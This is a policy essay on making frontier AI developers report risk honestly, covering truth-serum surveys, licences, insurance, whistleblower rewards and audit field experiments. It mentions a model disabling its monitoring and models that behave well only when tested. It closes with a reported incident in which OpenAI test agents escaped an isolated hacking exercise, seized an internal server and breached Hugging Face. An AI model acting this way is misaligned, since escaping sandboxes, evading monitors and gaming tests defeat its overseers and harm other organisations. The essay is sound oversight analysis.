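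Suppose the government multiplies each score by a dollar amount, the payment scale. In the example with 30% and 20%, a developer that switches from an honest "1% or more" to "under 1%" lowers its score from 0.405 to −0.134, a loss of 0.539 points. If the lie saves it $100 million in fees, the scale must be at least $100 million / 0.539, or about $186 million, to cancel that gain. At that scale, an honest developer receives about $75 million and a liar owes about $25 million.

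That sum leaves out the penalty for bad predictions. It assumes that the developer cares only about its average profit and that its own answer barely changes the shares. It also assumes that the developer knows how the survey will turn out, which makes the scheme look better than it is. An alarmed expert in the table above cannot be sure that the danger is high, and expects to lose only 0.304 points by lying. For a developer in that position, the scale would have to be about $329 million.

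The $100 million is also an assumption, and the real figure would depend on how the government combines the answers. Suppose it takes a simple average of 100 estimates and one developer says 0.1% instead of 5%. The average falls by 0.049 percentage points, which for a $1 trillion disaster takes $490 million off the fee. To offset that at 0.539 points per lie, the scale would have to rise to about $909 million. If the government used the median (the middle estimate), a single lie or a single honest warning would hardly change the result.

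Payments this large would also seem strange to honest people. In the example, a developer that sincerely answered "under 1%" would owe the government about $25 million for holding the same opinion as 70% of the experts. The government could add a flat sum to every payment so that nobody owes anything, which would cost more but wouldn't change the incentives. It could also keep the large payments for developers and pay the independent experts modestly.

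### Too few respondents who know the same things

The truth serum belongs to a family of schemes that reward people by comparing their answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) uses academic peer review to illustrate an older scheme, peer prediction. A good paper should draw many positive reviews and a bad one many negative reviews, so an editor who cannot observe quality can learn about it by comparing the reviews. This works if the reviewers start with the same beliefs and each sees a noisy signal of the paper's quality.

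Prelec's rule also requires participants to start from the same beliefs, although the government does not have to know what those beliefs are. His proof applies to very large groups. Including independent experts could make the group large enough, but experts on AI risk disagree about much more than the latest evidence. If one expert thinks catastrophe is nearly impossible and another thinks it nearly certain, they may interpret the same test result differently, and neither can infer much about other people's answers from their own.

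The scheme fails when only one company knows a fact. Suppose a developer discovers that an unreleased model has been disabling the software that monitors it. Nobody else knows this, so the developer has no reason to think that other respondents will be alarmed. It expects 10% of them to answer "1% or more" where they predicted 12%. The honest answer, "1% or more", would then earn ln(0.10/0.12) = −0.182, and the lie would earn ln(0.90/0.88) = 0.022. At a scale of $186 million, the developer makes an extra $38 million by hiding the problem, on top of any saving on its fee. Larger payments would increase the reward for lying. The survey would have paid developers to hide facts of this kind, such as Anthropic's early knowledge of Claude Mythos Preview.

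Published surveys cause a related problem. Trout would ban participants from polling experts shortly before the government's survey, because their predictions must come from private knowledge. If everyone can already predict the result accurately, then x̄ₖ equals ȳₖ, every information score is ln(1) = 0, and honest answers earn nothing. But surveys of AI researchers' views on extreme risks are already public, and Trout cites one with thousands of respondents. A yearly government survey would worsen the problem, unless the government kept the results secret from the developers whose fees it was setting.

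Even with suitable respondents, honesty pays only if a respondent expects enough of the others to be honest. If developers expect everyone to play down the risk, they may all do so. In some related schemes, respondents earn more by settling on a false pattern of answers than by telling the truth. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) credits Prelec with proving that, under the truth serum, no other stable pattern gives a higher expected information score than honesty. In one experiment the paper cites, however, online workers were honest more often when paid a fixed wage than when paid through peer prediction.

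Developers could also collude. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) describes an ideal payment rule as one that deters coalitions of any size, even if the members follow different strategies and pay each other. The paper offers remedies for some weaker forms of collusion. Coalitions are easier to deter when their members cannot make side payments or cannot find one another. Frontier developers know who the others are, and some already have large contracts with each other that could easily hide a side payment. Trout relies on heavy fines for collusion, modest rewards for whistleblowers, and enough independent experts to make the developers a small minority.

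### Ignoring what a developer says about its own risk

Trout's other remedy for the conflict of interest is to calculate each developer's fee without using that developer's own answer, so that it can report a high risk without paying more. Trout describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma. The developers would all pay less if they agreed to understate the risks, but any one of them could raise its competitors' fees by telling the truth.

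However, a developer can raise its rivals' fees even more by exaggerating the danger. Suppose a developer has reassuring evidence, but can add $100 million to the fee of each of four rivals by claiming to be alarmed. If every dollar a rival pays is worth ten cents to this developer, because the rival trains fewer models or charges its customers more, the lie is worth $40 million. In the table above, lying lowers a reassured expert's score by 0.327 points, so the government would need a payment scale of at least $122 million per point to keep the developer honest. Leaving a developer's answer out of the calculation of its own fee therefore removes a reason to understate the danger, but leaves a probably smaller reason to exaggerate it. For instance, a developer that keeps its model weights private might exaggerate the danger of rivals that publish theirs.

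The remedy also discards information. Little is lost if the survey covers only models of a certain size, because a developer's knowledge still affects the fees of others. More is lost if the survey covers each company separately so that careful companies can pay less. In setting a company's fee, the government then ignores the only respondent that knows how that company behaves. This weakens Trout's case for surveying developers, which rests on their private knowledge, because they have the most private knowledge about themselves.

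A different liability rule could weaken the temptation to exaggerate. A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would tie developers' finances together so that all of them would help pay if one caused a disaster. Each developer would then have a reason to find out how dangerous its rivals are and to help them become safer. But developers would also talk to each other more, which could make it easier for them to collude in the survey.

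### Letting developers choose their rules

Under a menu, the government offers several sets of rules and infers what kind of company it faces from the set the company picks, without asking about risk. The Harvard economist Roland Fryer recommended this for AI in March 2026. His *The Economics of Regulating AI* starts from the information asymmetry between regulators and companies. Fryer also reports working with companies that gave up hiring algorithms because the legal exposure was not worth it, even though the algorithms selected people on merit better than human judgment alone.

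A simple menu has two tracks. On the open track, a developer faces light rules but gives a certified auditor full access, with a ruinous penalty for hiding anything. On the closed track, it keeps its information private but pays for all the harm it causes. Suppose the open track costs $50 million to comply with, and a careless developer caught by the auditor pays a $1.5 billion penalty. On the closed track, a careful developer would pay an expected $100 million for harm, and a careless one $500 million.

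| Developer | Expected cost of open track | Expected cost of closed track | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $50 million | $100 million | Open |
| Careless, audits catch 50% | $800 million | $500 million | Closed |
| Careless, audits catch 10% | $200 million | $500 million | Open |

The menu saves auditors from having to examine every company, but it depends on good audits. A careless developer chooses the closed track, and so identifies itself, only because auditors would probably catch it on the open track. If audits are poor, it chooses the open track along with the careful developers, and the government learns nothing.

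Developers on the closed track may be judgment-proof. The careless developer's $500 million could represent a 1% chance of losing its entire $50 billion in assets in a disaster that costs the public $1 trillion. The true expected harm is $10 billion, and the developer expects to pay a twentieth of it. The government can still infer from the developer's choice of track that it is dangerous, but the choice does little to make the developer safer. A developer that does not know how risky its own model is may also sincerely choose the wrong track.

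### Licences that pay only compliant companies

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) turns the choice into a bet on test results. A company pays an entry fee to sell an AI service and picks a licence from a list. The licence caps the price the company may charge, based on how its model performs on the regulator's data. The regulator designs the list so that a company whose model breaks the rules cannot expect to earn back the fee with any licence, while a company that follows them can make a profit with at least one.

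In one experiment, a company pays a fee of 15 units to enter, and a licence can pay at most 250. The simplest licence would pay the company 250 if its model passes a statistical test and nothing if it fails. If models that break the rules pass at most 6% of the time, a company entering one earns at most 250 × 0.06 = 15 on average, which is no more than the fee. A company with a compliant model that passes 60% of the time earns 150 on average. A company that knows its model breaks the rules will therefore stay away, without the regulator having to trust anything the company says.

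The experiment used photographs of birds. One image classifier had learnt to recognise waterbirds partly by the water behind them, which the imaginary regulator prohibited. A second had been trained to rely less on the background. As the test data accumulated, the second classifier's licence rose to the maximum, while the first never recovered its fee.

Singh and colleagues also prove when such a list of licences can exist. Any random mixture of models that break the rules must also break the rules, and the set of forbidden results must include its boundary. Many sensible rules fail the first condition. Suppose a model must be at least 70% accurate for each of two groups of people. One model scores 95% for the first group and 50% for the second, and another scores 50% and 95%. Both break the rule. But a company that answers each query with one of the two models, chosen at random with equal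 probability, will be 72.5% accurate for both groups and pass without improving either model.

The regulator can close this loophole by banning these mixtures, but that would exclude some companies that comply. It can instead judge models by their average accuracy across the groups, which nobody can manipulate by mixing. But in this example each model averages 72.5%, so both would pass despite serving one group badly. Checklists have the same weakness. Singh and colleagues show that a regulator may be able to enforce each item separately but not the whole list perfectly.

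For frontier AI, the greater limitation is that the licence rewards a company with revenue from customers, so it does not affect a model that the company uses only for its own research. The outcome of the bet also depends on test results, which reveal little about very rare disasters. A model that can recognise a test (evaluation awareness) might behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

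### Insurers with money at stake

A survey respondent who is paid to be honest loses little if an honest estimate turns out to be wrong. An insurer has more at stake, because it loses money on claims if it underestimates a risk and loses the customer if it charges too much. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that governments should use this incentive by requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers can hire the same specialists as any auditor, monitor the developer during the policy, and refuse to continue cover until it fixes a problem.

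Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing company, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who wanted honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. People who want private companies to certify AI developers often cite its success, but Weil argues that this history weakens their case. Weil sees a better model for AI in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund to rate how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Weil expects insurers to charge more where an AI model is hard to assess. A developer could then lower its premium by opening up to outside evaluators, so insurance would reward disclosure even if no law required it. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance probably will not work unless the developer is already legally liable for the harm.

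The premium is much less informative about catastrophes. Suppose a $1 trillion disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening in a year, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. An insurer with $20 billion in capital can lose only $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $20 million. It has almost no reason to find out whether the probability is 0.1% or 0.2%. Weil accepts this and proposes that insurers disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and that public oversight of extreme risks continue. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

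Insurers also lack the records of past losses that they normally use to set prices. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a think-tank report, therefore recommends a federal database of AI incidents. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before any had been lost, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. They did so by setting cautious prices. But a cautious price reflects the insurer's ignorance as well as the risk, and a government cannot easily separate the two.

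Terrorism posed a similar problem after the attacks of September 2001. Each year, the US Treasury now describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires all but the smallest insurers in its terrorism programme to estimate what it would cost them. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the whole programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year. Modelled losses from one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants that released a lot of radioactive material, exceeded $240 billion. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI. It would suit the second step of Trout's scheme, where an agency estimates how much damage a disaster would do. It would not supply the probability of a disaster, which is harder to estimate and is what Trout wants the truth serum for.

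Investors could supply a probability by buying catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends for risks too large for insurers. The buyer of such a bond earns extra interest but loses the money invested if a specified disaster happens. If investors wanted 3 percentage points of extra interest on a one-year bond that would lose everything in a disaster, they would probably think the chance of that disaster was at most about 3%. They would still be guessing from outside the company unless the developer shared information with them.

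Trout has also moved towards insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) collects cases in which insurers enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, and others in which they charged too little to win customers or encouraged policyholders to hide information. Trout concludes that a broad insurance requirement would work badly for AI, but that a narrow one could work if it covered only catastrophic risks, encouraged a specialised insurer, and barred developers from insuring themselves through a company they own. Trout now works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

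The specialised insurer would ideally be a mutual, owned by the developers it insures. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani suggest that a mutual could enforce standards and have members review each other's incidents. These reviews would reveal private knowledge that the survey cannot, because members would examine actual incidents at a rival whose accidents they might have to pay for. But members would also share an interest in keeping their findings from the government, so the law would have to require the mutual to report them.

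### Paying insiders to come forward

These schemes do little to reveal a fact that one company knows and wants to hide, but some of its employees may know it too. Trout's whistleblower rewards are meant to expose collusion in the survey, but a government could also offer them for exposing any false report or illegal concealment.

Even a small chance that an employee will report a lie can remove the developer's gain from telling it. In the earlier example, with a $200 million gain from lying and a $1.5 billion penalty, a 13.3% chance of exposure is enough. Suppose three employees know the truth and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, which is just enough. With 20 employees, it is 64%. These figures assume that employees decide independently, but colleagues who share friends, loyalties and company stock are likely to stay silent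 together.

The reward has to be large enough to outweigh that stock. American securities law offers whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. At 10%, a $1.5 billion penalty would earn the whistleblower $150 million, enough to make up for almost any lost career. A $3 million penalty would earn $300,000, which may be less than a senior researcher's shares would lose in the scandal. If penalties are small, the government would do better to pay a fixed reward. A fixed reward could also cover reports of dangerous facts that the law doesn't require the company to disclose, where there is no penalty to share.

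A company that fears being reported by its staff may tell fewer of them about problems, and may leave out those best able to fix them. Large rewards will also attract mistaken and invented accusations. But an employee can tell officials which model to ask about and where the test results are, which gives an auditor a far better chance of exposing a lie than picking a report at random.

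## Experiments and field studies: auditors, inspectors and rewards for truth-telling

The best experiments on audits, inspections and payments for honesty come from outside AI. They studied Indian factories, American workplaces, Danish taxpayers and academic psychologists, and tested assumptions in the theory, such as that an auditor who finds a violation will report it.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they check

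Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has made factories with high pollution potential hire private auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, although nobody may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files false reports can lose certification. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile factory. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking the measurements at all.

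The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. The control group of 240 plants kept their existing audit arrangements. For the other 233, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

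The results for airborne particles show what had been going on. This table gives the share of readings that fell just below the legal limit (between 75% and 100% of it), where an auditor who wanted to make up a harmless-looking number would put it:

| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

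At plants that hired their own auditors, the repeat readings exceeded the limit 59% of the time, but the auditors' readings did so only 7% of the time. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings at these plants falsely showed compliance. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

These figures give a rough value for *d*, the chance that an audit detects a lie, in the honesty condition. Across all pollutants, the repeat readings found violations in 44.3% of cases at ordinary plants, while the auditors reported them in 15.5%, about a third as many. After the reform, the auditors reported about 86% as many violations as the re-checkers found. In the earlier example of a developer that gains $200 million from a lie and risks a $1.5 billion penalty, that improvement would reduce the share of reports the regulator must audit from 38% to 16%, without a larger fine.

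In the second year, 15 audit firms audited both plants that had hired them and plants that had not, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not. Better auditors therefore do not explain the improvement, and an auditor's good reputation is limited evidence of what that auditor will report for a client who can choose another auditor next year.

Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues trace this pattern to the penalties. Honest reports changed a plant's behaviour only if the plant expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less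 than 10% of the time when the excess was under 50%.

The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because every treated plant received the whole package. Reported pollution jumped at these plants just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise it. They doubt that higher pay alone would have worked, since an auditor could have kept the money or passed some of it back to the client. They also warn that the re-checkers might start colluding with the auditors over time. The reform also did not get more plants to file audit reports. Around 30% in each group filed none in a given year, although the law allows the regulator to close a plant for this.

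The accuracy bonus resembles the withdrawable fee that Bova and co-authors proposed for AI auditors. Their scheme depends on the government somehow discovering an auditor's failure. In Gujarat, routine re-checks revealed such failures without an accident having to happen first. The reform cost about $1,300 per plant and had estimated benefits of $7,300 from lower pollution, though the researchers call these numbers tentative.

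### Twice as many inspections, little less pollution

The same team also tested whether the regulator's own inspectors would achieve more if they visited more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which the regulator doubled the inspection rate at half of a group of plants, choosing the plants for the extra visits at random. Compliance increased only slightly. The experiment covered 960 plants, including the 473 in the audit experiment (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"*, 2018).

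The extra inspections hardly changed average pollution. Among plants that received no letter reminding them of the legal emission limits, those with extra inspections polluted 0.016 standard deviations less on average than the rest, with a margin of error about ten times as large. The letter had no significant effect either.

Lenient treatment of the extra inspection reports does not seem to be the reason. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which inspections belonged to the experiment, and Duflo and colleagues found no sign that the officials treated the two groups differently.

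The researchers blame poor targeting of the extra inspections. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose. Since the regulator rarely imposed harsh penalties for small violations, many of the extra inspections went to plants that had little to fear from being caught. In a simulation based on the experiment, inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Even so, Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would lower emissions.

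This complicates the theoretical case for random audits, because an agency with good clues wastes effort when it ignores them. A sensible regulator would base most visits on its suspicions and choose the rest at random, partly to learn whether those suspicions are right.

### Workplace inspections that prevented injuries

Random inspections did better in California, where the state safety agency randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries between 1996 and 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar uninspected ones. Relative to the comparison group, injury rates fell by 9.4% (range 2% to 18%) and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (range 8% to 51%), though both estimates are imprecise. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost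 jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

The agency chose workplaces at random, but the researchers did not have the list it chose from, so they built a comparison group from firms in the same industry and region. The Department of Labor's review of the study rates its evidence as moderate because the two groups might have differed in ways that nobody measured.

A later study of a federal inspection programme did have the list. In some areas, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a lottery to choose which workplaces with high injury rates to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a funder's summary of the study, covers 13,251 workplaces in the lotteries of 2001 to 2010. Inspected workplaces had about 4% fewer serious injuries over four years. If inspections did nothing, a result at least that strong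 would occur about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel's published article, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), gives a larger effect for the same programme, with 9% fewer serious injuries over five years, or 2.4 injuries avoided per inspection. The 4% estimate is conservative because OSHA later inspected about a quarter of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, making the two groups more alike. But the researchers had committed to that calculation in advance, so they could not have chosen it for its result. The effect in California may well have been smaller than 9.4% too.

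Johnson and colleagues also calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most, and nearly as many by inspecting those where it expected the most injuries. This agrees with the Gujarat experiment's finding on targeting and helps explain why random inspections worked better in America. OSHA held its lotteries only among workplaces that had already reported several times the average injury rate, so inspectors were likely to find something worth fixing even on a random visit.

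An employer saves money when fewer workers are hurt, because injuries disrupt production and raise insurance costs, whereas a factory that installs a filter pays for cleaner air that other people breathe. An inspector can therefore help an employer by pointing out a hazard. METR helped Anthropic in this way when it found weaknesses in the company's monitoring, since a developer does not want its models to evade its controls. But if most of the damage from an accident would fall on the public, the developer is more like the factory and also needs to fear a penalty.

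### Self-reports and outside records

A regulator that relies on companies' own records can misread the effect of its inspections. Levine (2012) told Congress that the California team measured injuries through workers' compensation claims instead of the injury logs employers must keep, because inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order the employer to record more. An inspection can therefore raise the number of recorded injuries even as the workplace becomes safer. After OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

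Something similar may happen when governments start to enforce AI incident reporting. If a developer reports 10 incidents one year and 25 the next, its models may have become more dangerous, or its staff may have become more careful about recording incidents. To tell the difference, officials would need another source, such as reports from affected customers.

OSHA's federal programme shows how a regulator can use self-reports without trusting them completely. Every year the agency surveyed between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces about their injuries and used the answers to decide which ones to inspect, so an employer could avoid an inspection by reporting fewer injuries. Johnson and colleagues explain in their online appendix that OSHA countered this by auditing a random sample of answers and imposing large fines for inaccurate ones. It also put some workplaces on its inspection list because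 they had reported very low injury rates or had not replied. This resembles Townsend's advice to check the claims that bring a lighter burden.

Those audits found little misreporting, but they compared the survey answers with the employer's own log, so they could not catch an injury that a worker never mentioned or that the employer never wrote down. Research that Johnson and colleagues cite finds that employers report obvious injuries such as amputations quite accurately, but are less accurate about injuries that develop slowly, such as hearing loss. Similarly, comparing an AI developer's published summary with its internal test records would expose a false summary, but would not show that the company had decided not to run a test.

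Danish tax records show how much honest reporting can depend on whether an independent source reports the same information. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. Employers and banks had already told the authority about most of these people's income, such as wages and interest. Evasion was close to zero on that income but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported, such as earnings from self-employment.

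The following year, the authority sent letters threatening some taxpayers with an audit. The letters raised the income that people reported themselves but had no effect on income that third parties reported, where there was little evasion left to deter. The Danish letters told people that the chance of a check had risen, whereas the Gujarati reminder, which did not work, told plants about rules they presumably knew.

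Companies also seem more willing to confess when they are checked. The US Environmental Protection Agency offers reduced penalties to companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to use this offer if the government had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. They also disclosed more where the law gave them immunity for self-reported violations. Both results fit Kaplow and Shavell's theory, in which the guilty confess because they expect an audit and confessing brings a smaller penalty.

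But the study is observational, and inspectors do not choose facilities at random. They tend to visit places with more violations, which also have more to disclose, so an inspection could precede a disclosure without causing it. Statistical controls reduce this problem but cannot rule it out. The Danish letters are stronger evidence that the threat of an audit makes people more honest, but that evidence concerns individual taxpayers, not large companies.

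### Paying people to tell the truth

The experiments so far involve facts that somebody can eventually check. The Bayesian Truth Serum is meant for answers nobody can check, which makes it awkward to test, because an experimenter needs to know who is lying. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, solved this by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist, so anyone who claimed to recognise them was wrong.

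People whose pay depended on their truth-serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than people in control groups did. This held even when the experimenters also offered money for exaggerating. Participants who received the payments without being told the rule also claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, apparently because they learned from the payments. The truth serum also worked better than asking people to swear a solemn oath.

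John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) applied the method to a more sensitive subject in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*. They emailed nearly 6,000 academic psychologists to ask whether they had ever done things such as hiding inconvenient results, and about 2,000 answered. The researchers promised to donate to a charity of each respondent's choice. They told one group that a truth-serum score would determine the size of the donation, so honest answers would earn the charity more.

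Admissions were generally higher in that group. 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the control group, and 22.5% admitted to stopping data collection early because the desired result had appeared, compared with 15.6%. The incentive made less difference for practices that psychologists considered easier to defend. This is roughly what one would expect if the incentive worked by overcoming embarrassment, since people have less reason to hide what they are not ashamed of.

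Nobody knows how many of these psychologists had falsified data, so the study cannot show how much dishonesty remained. It treats more admissions as a sign of more honesty, which is a reasonable assumption because few people would falsely confess to fraud. Nearly two-thirds of those invited did not reply, and the people with the most to hide may have been among them.

The larger problem in applying these results to AI is that the respondents had little at stake. The psychologists answered anonymously, so those who confessed faced no investigation, and the reward was a donation to charity. In Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people could gain only small sums by exaggerating. Under Trout's proposal, the government would know which developer gave each answer, and a lie might save that developer $100 million in fees, as in the earlier example. No experiment has tested the rule with stakes close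 to that large, or on respondents whose lawyers could study it for weeks.

The respondents' private knowledge was also ordinary, in that a psychologist who has dropped an inconvenient result can guess that colleagues have done so too. Neither study tested the case where only one respondent knows a fact, in which the truth serum can reward lying.

The evidence supports modest uses of the truth serum. For example, it could improve an anonymous survey of AI company employees about how often their teams skip safety tests, since many employees would know something about the answer and none would owe a fee because of it. The evidence does not yet support using the truth serum to set fees of hundreds of millions of dollars.

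### What carries over to AI

The finding about auditors applies best to AI because it concerns a conflict of interest rather than anything specific to pollution. Outside assessors now generally examine frontier models with the developer's agreement, so one who writes a harsh report may not be invited back. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. They suggest that concern for reputation may keep standards higher where few auditors compete, but add that recent American history shows this is not enough without oversight.

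Copying the reform exactly would be difficult. A pollution auditor can learn a new plant in a day, while an assessor may need weeks to understand a developer's systems. For complex work such as financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues recommend assigning auditors for longer than a year. Few organisations can assess a frontier model, so a government would also have little choice in assigning them. Paying assessors from a central fund would be easier, and developers could still supply the money through a levy.

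Repeat checks of AI models would in one respect be easier than those in Gujarat, because a developer can store an exact copy of a model and a second team can run the same test on it a month later. Smoke from a chimney changes from day to day, so two honest readings can disagree. If the first assessor reported that the stored model failed 2% of the time and the second team finds 20%, a change in the model can't explain the difference.

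But the two teams could agree and both be wrong. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls for the day, so it mattered that the re-checkers arrived unannounced. A model that can tell when it is being tested may recognise the second test as readily as the first and behave well in both. The assessors would then receive their accuracy bonus even though both teams had reached the wrong answer.

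A government could measure its auditors more directly by planting problems for them to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the agent reports it. For AI, officials could ask a trusted team to train a hidden flaw into some copies of a model, then give an assessor both the altered and unaltered copies. If the assessor caught 12 of 20 planted flaws, the detection rate for flaws of that type would be about 60%. The unaltered copies would reveal false alarms. The test would not show how well the assessor finds flaws that nobody has thought of.

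Safety agencies can inspect only "a tiny proportion" of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), so they have to choose which ones to visit. There are so few frontier AI developers that a government could inspect every one each month. Inspectors would instead have to choose what to examine at each company, among many experiments and more internal messages than anyone could read. The lesson from Gujarat probably applies to that choice, so inspectors should follow up on employee tips and odd test results while also examining some records at random.

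The Danish result suggests looking for facts about developers that somebody else also knows. If cloud companies told the government how much computing power their customers rent, and chip sellers told it how many chips they deliver, a developer would find it harder to hide a large training run. These reports would reveal less about developers that own their data centres, and almost nothing about how a model behaved in an internal safety test. In those cases the government needs audits, as it does for self-employed taxpayers.

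The risk of catastrophe is what a government most wants to reduce, but it is also the hardest outcome to study. The researchers in Gujarat could measure emissions, and those in California could count compensation claims. If a reform halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, researchers would have to watch one group of developers with the reform and another without it for about 2,300 years each to detect the difference. In practice, they would have to count something more frequent, such as near misses or weaknesses in monitoring, and hope that reducing those also reduces the risk of catastrophe. A safer workplace has fewer sprains and probably fewer deaths, but it is much less clear that an AI developer with fewer minor incidents is also less likely to cause a disaster.

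The small number of developers is a separate obstacle. If a government randomly assigned auditors to three of six developers, there would be 20 ways to choose the three. Even if the reform had no effect, those three would have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking as the best three. The clearest possible result would therefore only just meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and with four developers no result could meet it.

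Governments could get around this by randomising within companies. If five developers each made 40 checkable claims a year about their models, officials could randomly pick 100 of the 200 to recheck, announcing only that they would recheck half. They would learn how often the claims were wrong and which assessors had missed the errors. To measure whether rechecks improve honesty, they could tell developers beforehand which kinds of claim were more likely to be rechecked, and change the kinds at random each year. Developers might then shift their dishonesty to the claims less likely to be rechecked, which would make the rechecks look more effective than they were.

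## What developers' reports and outside audits have revealed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off to measure its models' full abilities. The exercises were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but the agents found a way to reach it. OpenAI later wrote in a technical report that much of the activity came from an internal research model it did not intend to release.

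The attack offers a rare check on self-reporting because the victim, another technology company, had its own logs and reasons to publish.

### Who noticed the attack

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried it out, and told the public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert that staff did not yet connect with Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files their own agents had stored, compared findings with Hugging Face, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

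OpenAI also lists warnings from before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents in the hacking exercises, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. The responders took the server offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and the exercises resumed on 7 July. The agents were on the internet by the next day and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

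OpenAI needed almost eight weeks from the May sighting to understand what its agents were doing, and during that time it seems to have hidden nothing from outsiders that its own leaders knew. Some responders had known about the agents' message board since June, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not recognize its importance. A law that punishes false reports would not have helped, because nobody had yet assembled the facts needed for a true one. It is less clear whether an outside official on site would have helped. An official who read the June alert might have asked for the run to stop, or might have made the same judgment as the on-call staff.

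### Why state law probably did not apply

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. But the Hugging Face attack fits the law's definition of such an incident poorly. Most of the definition concerns incidents that kill or injure someone, or harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt in the attack, and nothing suggests damage on that scale.

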